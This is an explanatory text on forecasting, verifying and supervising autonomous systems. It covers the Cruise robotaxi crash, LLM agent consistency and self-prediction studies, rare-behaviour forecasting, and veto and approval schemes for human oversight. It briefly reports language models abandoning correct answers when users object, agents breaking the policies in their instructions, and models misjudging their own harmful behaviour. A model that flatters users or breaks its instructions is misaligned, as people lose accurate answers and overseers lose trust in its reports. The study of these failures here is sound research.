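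A rule can also look right but have consequences that its programmers missed. Dennis and Fisher describe a simulated smart home that could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. It followed the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The programmers gave the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. When there was a fire at night, people couldn't leave without light, so the lights were a means of saving them. Since the lights counted as bad, the principle ruled out turning them on, and the house did not evacuate anyone.

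The program had followed its principle correctly, so checking whether it did would not have exposed the problem. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend also checking specific scenarios, such as whether the house always evacuates its occupants in a fire, by day or night. They use the example to argue against relying on users to approve the rules in advance, since most people would have approved these rules.

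### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had no passengers. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the investigators' reports to reconstruct what followed. The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

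Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted a month later, explains the choice. After a crash, software called the Collision Detection Subsystem decides whether the car stays where it is or pulls over out of traffic, based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software classified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over. Cruise said in the filing that this could happen again if a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

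The recall covered all 950 copies of Cruise's driverless software that included the subsystem. After about three weeks of reviewing driving records and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It stopped operating its driverless cars on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permit. Its remedy was a software update that, it said, would have kept the car still on 2 October. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to the road, but they never returned. When NHTSA, the American regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, its *ODI Resume* (2025) noted that Cruise had gone out of business.

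Suppose engineers had treated this subsystem as a rational agent and proved that it pulls over only if it believes the type of crash calls for it. The car would have satisfied that property on 2 October, because it wrongly believed it had been in a side impact and chose the one of its two options that suited that type of crash. According to Koopman, the investigators found no hardware or software failure. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, which was a second false belief.

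A better property might have exposed the danger. Consider two possible requirements for a car that has just hit something:

- it never moves if it believes that somebody is underneath
- it moves only if it believes that nobody is underneath

The first requirement allows a car to drive off when it has no belief either way. The Cruise car had lost track of the pedestrian just before the impact, and although a side camera showed her legs throughout, the software never classified them as a person. The car would therefore have met the first requirement while dragging her. The second requirement would have kept the car still, unless the software had wrongly recorded that the space was empty.

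A model checker could have found this fault because it tries rare combinations of beliefs as readily as common ones. A test fleet driving a million miles a month would need between ten months and eight years, on average, to encounter one such crash. But the checker could have found the fault only if someone had thought of the second requirement. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. He suggests that the car should have needed a remote operator's permission before moving again, which would have been safer even with both false beliefs.

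### Policies without explicit beliefs

A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no entry labelled "safe" for a model checker to inspect. An engineer can still prove things about its inputs and outputs. Suppose a tiny network receives the gap *g* to an obstacle and calculates

*h* = max(0, 30 − *g*)

score for braking − score for holding course = 0.2*h* − 1

For any gap between 10 and 20 metres, *h* is between 10 and 20, so the difference is between 1 and 3. Because the difference is always positive, the car ranks braking above holding course at every gap in that range, including untested ones.

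Verification tools can pass such ranges through larger networks one layer at a time. The ranges tend to become too wide because the simplest version of the method treats each number as independent. If two parts of the network both pass on the same gap, their difference is always zero, but the method only establishes that it lies between −10 and 10. The tool may then fail to confirm a property that is true.

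The more basic difficulty is stating the property to be verified. "The gap is between 10 and 20 metres" is easy to write as a range of numbers, but nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. A tool can prove that small changes to one photograph leave the car's action the same, but that proof gives little assurance about photographs of other pedestrians.

Engineers can instead extract explicit rules, for example by training a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) to imitate the network. They can then check the tree exhaustively, but the resulting proof applies only to the tree. If the network agrees with the tree 99% of the time and makes ten decisions a second, the two differ about once every ten seconds on average, and the proof does not cover those decisions. Engineers can avoid this problem by having the tree drive the car and using the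 network only to train it, though the car may then drive less well.

Models such as Alpamayo-R1 explain themselves in words, but these explanations are not a shortcut to verifying the rule, because nothing in a language model guarantees that the path follows from the stated reason. A rational agent, by contrast, can carry out a plan only if it holds the beliefs in the plan's context.

Dennis and Fisher accept that current methods may be unable to formally verify purely learned ethical behavior. They see more hope in systems that learn rules from data and store them as explicit statements. Such a system could check these statements against standard scenarios whenever the rules change. *Formal Raising* (2026) applies ethical verification throughout a system's development and uses an adjustable order of priority for conflicting rules.

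### Who supplies the beliefs

In a hybrid design, a neural network perceives the road and explicit rules make the decisions, so engineers can at least verify the decisions. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends hybrid designs for this reason. They also make mistakes easier to trace. Cruise could explain its car's behavior in one sentence because the software had recorded a type of collision and acted on it. A network that went straight from images to steering might have done the same thing without leaving such a record.

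The objection is that the learned part still supplies the beliefs, which is where the Cruise car went wrong. Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, gives the example of a car that wants to turn across the path of an oncoming car, which is safe only if the other car is fast enough to clear the junction first. The turning car believes, correctly, that red cars are fast and blue ones slow, but at a distance its sensor swaps the two colours. It therefore judges the turn safe when the oncoming car is slow and unsafe when it is fast, although in this example it gets a correct reading before it has to decide. Rakow shows how to calculate, for a given set of sensors and possible beliefs, whether any way of forming beliefs would let the car achieve its goals. If none would, the designer needs better sensors or a different task.

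A system can also test new information before accepting it as a belief. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a self-driving car that checks what it perceives against background knowledge, such as where pedestrians are likely to be, and discards the data or raises a warning if something doesn't fit. Such a check might have flagged a side impact as doubtful, because the car had been tracking a pedestrian directly ahead less than half a second earlier. But it might also have discarded data showing the pedestrian underneath the car, since people are rarely there.

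The remaining possibility is to measure how often the beliefs are wrong and include that in the proof. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) divides a task into scenarios with different environmental conditions. In each scenario, the method replaces the neural network with a simple probabilistic model based on the network's performance on recorded data. It then calculates a limit on the whole system's probability of error, even if conditions change arbitrarily between scenarios. The two test cases are a system that guides aircraft along taxiways and a simulated small racing car.

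This makes it possible to quantify the objection. If a network mistakes an occupied lane for a free one 2% of the time, and a verified agent swerves only into lanes the network classifies as free, the car will swerve into an occupied lane at most 2% of the times it meets an obstacle while the next lane is occupied. But the 2% figure is only as reliable as the recordings used to measure it. Cruise estimated that its cars would have had to drive at least 10 million miles to record another crash like the one on 2 October, and a single example is too few to measure an error rate.

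## Forecasting the choice, and forecasting the result without it

Engineers can't verify every policy, but an operator can still estimate how likely the system is to choose each option. Sometimes the operator can also forecast the result without forecasting the choice.

### Measuring a forecast

Suppose an operator thinks the car will brake with a probability of 80%, swerve with 15% and hold its course with 5%. **Entropy** measures how much uncertainty this forecast leaves. For options with probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, Shannon's formula is

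*H* = −(*p₁* log₂ *p₁* + … + *pₙ* log₂ *pₙ*)

The entropy is in bits. It is zero if one option is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ *n*, if all *n* options are equally likely. The operator's forecast has an entropy of 0.88 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three options.

Entropy doesn't show whether a forecast is right, since an operator who is certain and wrong also has an entropy of zero. To find that out, the operator has to compare the forecasts with what the car did. The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the two:

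*Brier score* = (1/*N*) · the sum over *i* of (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Here *cᵢ* is the forecast probability that the car brakes for obstacle *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if it brakes and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

A forecast is **calibrated** if the car brakes about 80% of the time when the forecast is 80%, and likewise for every other figure. To measure this, analysts sort the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and calculate

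*calibration error* = the sum over groups *j* of (*nⱼ*/*N*) · |*ȳⱼ* − *c̄ⱼ*|

where *nⱼ* is the number of forecasts in the group, *ȳⱼ* is the share of those occasions on which the car braked, and *c̄ⱼ* is the average forecast.

A calibrated forecast can still be of little use. Suppose the car meets 100 obstacles and brakes for 80 of them. An operator who says 80% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. A second operator, who can see how far away each obstacle is, says 95% for the 80 farthest and 20% for the 20 nearest. The car brakes for 76 of the far ones and four of the near ones, so this operator is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better Brier score of 0.07.

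The better-informed operator has more **discrimination**, the ability to tell in advance when the car will brake and when it won't. A common measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that the forecast was higher for a randomly chosen occasion when the car braked than for a randomly chosen occasion when it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

### Easy to forecast and still dangerous

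Now suppose the car brakes with a probability of 0.98, which causes harm of 1, and swerves with a probability of 0.02, which causes harm of 100 (invented figures in arbitrary units). The entropy is only 0.14 bits, and an operator who always predicts braking is right 98% of the time. The expected harm is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98

The swerve contributes 2 of the 2.98, or about two thirds. So the operator's predictions fail only on the occasions that cause most of the harm.

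Entropy does not depend on harm. If the car swerved 98% of the time and braked 2%, the entropy would still be 0.14 bits, but the expected harm would be 98.02. If a car were equally likely to take either of two actions, each with a harm of 1, the entropy would be 1 bit, about seven times as much, but the expected harm would be about a third of that in the original example.

The Brier score is nearly as insensitive. The table shows what happens if the operator underestimates the true 2% chance of a swerve.

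| Forecast chance of a swerve | Expected Brier score | Expected harm according to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 2.98 |
| 1% | 0.0197 | 1.99 |
| 0% | 0.0200 | 1.00 |

An operator who rules out swerving has a Brier score only 0.0004 worse but misses two thirds of the harm. A good average score is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the rare harmful action needs a separate estimate.

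*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) follows this principle. It combines several measures of an agent's reliability into one score but leaves out safety, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

### Repeating the same task

The simplest way to estimate the probabilities is to give a system the same task many times and count how often it makes each choice. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reports 8,000 runs, in which four language models each answered 200 questions ten times. Each question required facts from more than one document. The models had three tools, which let them search for documents, open one, and submit an answer. The temperature was 0.7, so the models drew their tokens at random.

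| Model | Distinct action sequences in ten runs | Correct when there were at most two sequences | Correct when there were four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% |

Even with only three tools, every model took several different routes to an answer. In half of the Llama agent's tasks, the routes diverged at the second step. Consistency and accuracy are linked partly because a hard question can make an agent both inconsistent and wrong. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link stayed strong for Gemini, became weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude.

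An operator can use this variation as a warning. Mehta calculated what would happen if an agent attempted each question three times and answered only when all three attempts agreed. Accuracy rose from 74–82% to 87–88% for three of the models, but they answered only 54–62% of the questions. Gemini gained about one percentage point. The check can't catch a mistake that the agent makes every time, and 61% of Claude's errors were of this kind. It is also hard to apply to a car, which meets each obstacle only once outside a simulator.

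Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a probability. Mehta's formula guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the observed share of the most common answer is within 0.43 of its true probability. If eight runs in ten agree, the true probability could be as low as 0.37. The formula is cautious, but an operator who wants to know whether an action has a probability of 1% or 2% needs far more than ten runs.

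Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on 165 open-ended questions and 26 airline customer-service tasks, with five runs of each. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, which leaves mainly variation from the servers' arithmetic. The agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in different orders. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, in 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks, the agents reliably used the same tools in the same order but varied the details they gave the tools. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement.

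Both kinds of variation can matter to an operator. The order of tools matters because an airline's agent should check a customer's identity before it changes a booking. The details matter because an agent can use the right tools in the right order and still send a refund to the wrong account. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* found no significant link between variation in the details and success, but its tasks did not measure harm.

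More capable systems aren't always easier to forecast. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) compared agents' consistency across different tasks. For most agents, consistency and success rose together, but GPT-4o and an agent built on Llama-405B solved similar shares of the tasks while differing more than tenfold in consistency.

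### Asking a model what it would do

An operator can ask a language model what it is about to do, but can't ask a steering system. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how accurate such answers are. They measured how often models misbehaved, or did something else of interest, in nine sets of tests, then had the models predict their own rates. One set measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The 12 entries included three leading models, each with and without extended reasoning.

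Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The table shows averages over models and tests.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given its own past record | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same record | 0.28 |
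| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| The measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

The models predicted their own behavior less accurately than the outsider that read the same record, which suggests that they had no useful private knowledge of themselves. They were also no more accurate when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On harmful behavior, their forecasts were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject. The leading models were no more accurate about themselves than the smaller ones.

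The behavior of other models predicts a model's behavior well only when models behave alike. In tests of whether agents break the policies in their instructions, up to 97% of the measurable variation was specific to the model, and in one of these tests no forecasting method had a correlation above 0.24. The forecasters saw only the opening situation of a long task, so the result may partly reflect how hard such tasks are to predict, a difficulty that operators of real agents also face.

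Earlier studies were more encouraging. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behavior and found that they did better than other models trained to predict them. Blandfort and Pawar also found that such training can help, but it changed the models' behavior, so the predictions partly described how the models behaved before training. The paper also describes a less encouraging study, however, in which Laine and colleagues gave models two rules that applied equally well and asked which they would follow, which is close to asking whether a car will brake or swerve when it may do either. Every model did only slightly better than chance.

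*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a test that would make such forecasts easy to score. The model reads an ethical dilemma and, before reasoning step by step, states the probability that it will favour action A or action B afterwards. Researchers can then let it reason and compare the action it favours with its forecast.

Some agents also state how confident they are in their finished work. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models, especially Claude models, are better calibrated, but their stated confidence had become no better at separating successes from failures on the open-ended questions. In Mehta's tests, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.48–0.55, about the same as guessing, while agreement between runs reached 0.65–0.74.

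A model's explanations could still help somebody else predict it, whether or not it can predict itself. But the reason a model gives may not be the real one, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also points out. The outsider in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment worked from a record of measured behavior. Until somebody shows that explanations improve on predictions made from such a record, an operator with limited time should probably study the record.

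### Behavior too rare to appear in tests

A car that swerves for 2% of obstacles has a 13% chance of never swerving in 100 trials. The problem is much worse for a language model that answers millions of requests. If it does something harmful once in 100,000 requests on average, a test with 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing it, but it is almost certain to happen at least once in a million requests.

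Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from a small test. It relies on the fact that requests differ. Most may have practically no chance of producing the behavior, while a few have a small chance that a single response would usually fail to reveal. The method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of requests and estimate the probability *p* that each one produces the behavior, either from many responses or from the probabilities that the model gives to particular words.
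2. Keep the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line that relates the scores to the logarithm of how rare such a request is.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

The straight line comes from a branch of statistics called extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in big samples often follow one of a few standard patterns. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Extending the line gives a chance of about 1 in 460 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer could predict a serious risk even though the behavior never occurred in an ordinary test.

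Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried this on requests for dangerous information, among other things. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a range of sample sizes and models, 72% of the forecasts for the single riskiest request were that close. The method's estimates were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolates from the whole sample.

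A factor of ten is impressive for an event nobody has seen, but it leaves a wide range. If the car's 2% chance of swerving were uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, it could be from 0.2% to 20%, and the expected harm from 1.2 to 20.8. The forecast also depends heavily on which ten requests happen to be riskiest. It assumes that the requests in use resemble those in the test, so a developer can't rely on it for a new kind of request.

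### Training a system to be predictable

A designer can also change the system so that it is easier to forecast. In reinforcement learning, an agent normally gets no reward for being predictable, and some training methods encourage random actions to help it explore. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, add a penalty for unpredictability. They use the **entropy rate**, which is the average entropy per step of the path that the agent takes through its possible states:

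*h̄* = the limit, as *T* grows, of (1/*T*) · *H*(*X₀*, *X₁*, …, *X_T*)

where *Xₜ* is the state at step *t*. The agent then learns a policy that maximises

(expected total reward, with later rewards counting less) − *k* · *h̄*

A larger *k* puts more weight on predictability. During training, the software learns a model of which state follows each state and action, and uses it to penalise actions whose next state is hard to predict. This penalty leaves out the randomness of the policy itself, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that if a policy makes no random choices and minimises this simpler penalty, it also minimises the full entropy rate.

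They tested the method on a simulated car that earns rewards for driving at a target speed on a busy motorway and loses them for collisions. DQN and PPO are ordinary training methods, and the last two rows show results for a version of PPO with the penalty added.

| Training | Average speed | Entropy rate | Reward per run | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.51 | −0.37 | 17.51 | 0.84 |
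| PPO | 5.62 | −0.88 | 18.88 | 0.77 |
| Penalty, *k* = 0.1 | 5.11 | −1.43 | 21.05 | 0.74 |
| Penalty, *k* = 1 | 5.05 | −1.51 | 20.89 | 0.71 |

Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities such as speed, so only the differences matter. The fall from −0.88 to −1.51 means, roughly, that the squared error in predicting the next state dropped by almost half. This happened because the car slowed down and stopped overtaking. Its reward per step was about 9% lower than with PPO, but its runs lasted longer, presumably because it crashed less, so its total reward was higher. The totals varied a lot between runs, so that gain is less certain than the change in driving style.

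At a roundabout, however, the same penalty made the car drive through at a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of complexity and leaving it quickly kept entropy low. That behavior may be easy to forecast, but most people wouldn't want it from a car near a pedestrian crossing. A designer who adds this penalty therefore still has to specify what counts as safe.

The entropy rate also measures how well a standard algorithm can predict the car from its previous states, and a pedestrian may predict it better or worse than that. Jarne Ornia and colleagues add that the penalty can prevent an agent from learning the best behavior, that training has to balance several models at once, and that the method's effect is unclear when the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

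### Forecasting the result

A passenger usually cares less about whether the car will brake or swerve than about whether it will arrive safely. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues for forecasting such results directly, since people often want an AI system to do things they couldn't have thought of themselves.

In its main example, six self-driving systems all have an average performance of 62.5% on roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. One does well on straight roads and badly on winding ones, so a passenger can estimate its chances by looking at the route. Another system's performance depends on fog in a similar way. Two of the others succeed and fail in no obvious pattern. The passenger would do better with one of the predictable systems, because the passenger can choose not to use it when it is likely to fail.

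Forecasting the result requires records of successes and failures in different conditions, but no forecast of any particular action. An operator may even be able to forecast the result of actions they can't understand.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they could reasonably expect it to beat most opponents. Yudkowsky has used this example to argue that an observer can be more confident of a result than of the actions that produce it.

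Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* begins the argument with **Vinge's principle**, that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because anybody who could would be that smart themselves. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with greatly increased intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

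If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. To build a program that played better than they did, the programmers therefore had to give up foreseeing its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win. In Holland Michel's terms, Deep Blue had low operational predictability and high outcome predictability.

The principle applies to predictions people make by their own reasoning. Somebody with a second copy of the program could run it first and see which move it chose, without becoming any better at chess.

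Arbital uses a hypothetical second player, RandomBlue, to show that a forecast of the moves leaves something out. At each turn, an observer writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly.

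The two expectations are consistent because Deep Blue's choice is evidence about how good the move is. The chance of winning is

*P*(win) = the sum over moves *m* of *P*(*m*) · *P*(win, given that the player chose *m*)

The probabilities *P*(*m*) are the same for both players, but the chances of winning after each move are different.

Suppose there are only two moves. One is a quiet move that leads to a win half the time. The other sacrifices a piece, and the observer can't tell whether this is brilliant or a blunder. They give it a 20% chance of being brilliant, in which case the player wins 90% of the time, and an 80% chance of being a blunder, in which case the player wins 10% of the time. Deep Blue can tell, and sacrifices the piece only if it is brilliant. The observer therefore expects a sacrifice with 20% probability, and RandomBlue makes one with that probability whether it is brilliant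 or not.

| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sacrifice | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of winning after a sacrifice | 90% | 26% |
| Chance of winning after a quiet move | 50% | 50% |
| Overall chance of winning | 58% | 45% |

A single move makes a difference of 13 percentage points, and a game has dozens of moves. An opponent surprised by a move from Deep Blue should expect to do worse than before, because the program has probably found something the opponent missed, whereas an opponent surprised by a move from RandomBlue should expect to win sooner.

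An observer with unlimited computing power would know whether the sacrifice was brilliant and could predict Deep Blue's move. The gap between the two forecasts exists only because real observers can't work out all the consequences.

### What the chess argument needs

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they wrote the rules it used to compare positions. If an equally skilful program were trying to lose, an unexpected move would favor its opponent. Nobody writes down a neural network's goal in the same way, so an observer may have to infer it from past behavior. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. People could guess that it carries electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for, but they still wouldn't know whether the machine was safe to be near.

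The argument also depends on evidence that the system is competent. If a car swerves unexpectedly, the operator should be glad if it is like Deep Blue and has detected a danger the operator missed, but if it is like RandomBlue, something has gone wrong. Suppose that nine in ten of the car's unexpected swerves are around things that don't exist (an invented figure). The operator is then right to be alarmed by an unexpected swerve. The false detections in self-driving cars and the lower accuracy of Mehta's inconsistent agents suggest that a surprise from a current system is often a bad sign.

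The system must also be competent enough for the task. If Deep Blue played against a copy of itself, an observer using the same argument would expect both to win. Even a skilful driver can crash on black ice.

The argument does not apply to simple closed games such as tic-tac-toe, because a more intelligent player has no better moves to find. An operator also does not need it for a car 30 metres from an obstacle. If the earlier calculations of the car's stopping distance are right, the operator can expect it to stop based on physics, without relying on its judgement.

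### The steps and the side effects

Someone who can predict the overall result of a superhuman system's behavior still can't predict all the steps it will take to get there. This is Yampolskiy's main objection in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He writes that there are infinitely many ways to reach any goal, and that most of them are unsafe or undesirable.

In chess this hardly matters, because the rules allow only moves on a board and the worst side effect is a lost game. But a passenger who correctly expects a car to arrive on time doesn't know whether it will drive down a cycle lane to get there. The passenger could add to the forecast that nobody will get hurt, but it would still cover only the side effects they thought to include.

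Yampolskiy also offers a proof that superhuman systems are unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict all of such a system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and so be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is more intelligent than any person. This argument has the same gap as Vinge's principle, because a person who predicts the decisions by running a copy of the system hasn't become more intelligent. The proof also rules out only predictions that are precise and always right. A weak chess player can often predict that a strong one will recapture a piece, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than random guessing.

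Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible doesn't follow if a shield can make every permitted action safe. He quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some of the things a very advanced AI could do. That would be a bounded prediction, and it would need no insight into the system's plans.

But a software agent that is more capable than its operators may find steps that nobody listed for the shield to block. The operators can then infer little from its goal about what it might damage on the way.

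## Supervising a system whose next action is uncertain

An operator who can't predict what the car will choose may still be able to supervise the car. The ICRC lists three things a person needs in order to intervene: awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism such as a communication link or physical controls. The table compares four ways to arrange supervision.

| Arrangement | What the supervisor must know | Time needed while the system runs | How it fails |
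|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the permitted set in advance | whether every permitted action is acceptable in every expected situation | none | an action or situation comes up that nobody considered |
| Approve each choice | the proposed action and the current situation | a decision for every action, while the system waits | the supervisor approves out of habit, or the option expires |
| Let the system act unless vetoed | what the system is doing and whether it is a mistake | a reaction before the action takes effect | the veto comes too late, or stops a correct action |
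| Let the system ask when unsure | enough to answer the question | a decision for some actions, while the system waits | the system is sure and wrong |

Militaries already supervise autonomous weapons in several of these ways. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of them, the software recognises targets and a person decides whether to attack. Another 49 select and attack targets themselves, but a person watches almost all weapons of this kind and can stop them.

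### Approving in advance, or one action at a time

A supervisor who approves the permitted set does all the work before the system acts. According to the ICRC, militaries limit autonomous weapons in this way by using them only against objects or vehicles, placing them at sea or around bases where there are fewer civilians, and mostly switching on the autonomous mode for limited periods. Most of these limits concern the situation, which makes sense because an action acceptable at sea may be unacceptable in a town. For the car, an approval might read "brake or swerve, on a dry road, at up to 20 metres per second", and would lapse when rain starts.

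The supervisor may approve more than they realise, for example by allowing an agent to use a "run code" tool, and may not be watching when it matters.

Approving each choice gives the supervisor more control. Some countries have sentry weapons that identify and select human targets by themselves but need a person's approval to fire. A software agent can work the same way, since it can usually wait for an answer.

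Approving each action takes the supervisor's attention. If an agent proposes 200 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the supervisor spends 100 minutes a day on approvals. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a supervisor who approves everything without reading it is right 99.9% of the time, and so learns from experience to stop reading. The ICRC names two related problems. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, and the "moral buffer" is a feeling of distance from a decision because a machine stands between the person and the decision's effects.

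### Options that expire

*Autonomous Driving is Hard* (Bin Firoz, 2025) sorts driving decisions by how long they take. Choosing a route takes minutes to hours, overtaking or merging takes seconds to minutes, and braking takes milliseconds to seconds. A supervisor can easily approve a route and can sometimes approve overtaking, but can hardly ever approve braking.

Bin Firoz, a doctoral student at the University of York, illustrates this with a driving scenario in which each available manoeuvre has a deadline, after which it is no longer valid. The same is true of the running example. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop and 17.9 to swerve. If it holds its course while it waits for approval, the time left for an action is

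(gap − distance the action needs) / speed

| Gap when the car detects the obstacle | Braking expires after | Swerving expires after |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 2.75 s | 3.1 s |
| 60 m | 1.75 s | 2.1 s |
| 50 m | 1.25 s | 1.6 s |
| 40 m | 0.75 s | 1.1 s |

The car travels 30 metres in the 1.5 seconds a supervisor takes to react. If the gap was 60 metres when the supervisor began to react, both options are still open afterwards, but braking will work for only another quarter of a second. If the gap was 50 metres, the supervisor may approve braking when it can no longer prevent the collision. If it was 40 metres, both options have expired. The permitted set shown on the screen may therefore differ from the one that exists when the supervisor presses the button, so the display should remove each option early enough to allow for the supervisor's reaction time.

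A veto has a different problem, because the supervisor can react only after the car has begun to act. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car has already covered 21 of the 25 metres it needs to stop and slowed to 8 metres per second. If the car braked for a shadow, any driver close behind has already had to respond. If the car braked for a real obstacle 25 metres away, the veto releases the brakes 4 metres short of it. A swerve takes 0.89 seconds, so it is over before the supervisor can intervene.

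The 1.5-second figure also assumes that the supervisor is already watching the road. The University of York's guidance *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* calls it crucial to determine whether people can do what a system's safety requires of them. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, proposes that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible is to make sure they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. That perception would be hard to sustain in a car that is usually safe, since hours without a hazard are evidence that the situation is not hazardous.

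Vetoes make more sense for slower systems. A warehouse robot moving at 1 metre per second travels only 1.5 metres while its supervisor reacts. Ships may also leave more time, but the supervisor still has to judge whether an unexpected action is a mistake. According to the University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)*, a project on remote monitoring of ships, autonomous vessels are designed to leave their planned course when they detect a hazard, so a change of course may mean the ship has avoided a collision or a sensor is faulty. An operator who vetoed every deviation would also cancel those that prevent collisions. The project studied whether operators on shore can tell the difference in time to act.

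The supervisor's useful decisions about an emergency come before it happens. The supervisor can approve the set of permitted actions, cap the speed, or let the car brake first and leave any questions until it has stopped.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a robot planner that is the best-known version of the fourth arrangement. A person gives the robot an instruction in ordinary language, such as "place the bowl in the microwave". The counter may hold a plastic bowl and a metal one, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

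KnowNo builds a **prediction set**, a set of candidate actions that contains the right one with a stated probability. It works in five steps:

1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model scores each option by the probability it gives to that letter as the answer to a multiple-choice question.
3. Before the robot goes into use, engineers run the first two steps on past cases with known right answers, and use the scores of those answers to set a threshold.
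4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose among them. If the right one is missing, the person stops the robot.

The threshold comes from a statistical method called **conformal prediction**. Let *N* be the number of past cases and *ε* the error rate the user will accept. For each past case *i*, the engineers calculate

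*κᵢ* = 1 − (the score of the right answer)

and put these values in order from smallest to largest. The value in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, is called *q̂*, and the threshold is 1 − *q̂*.

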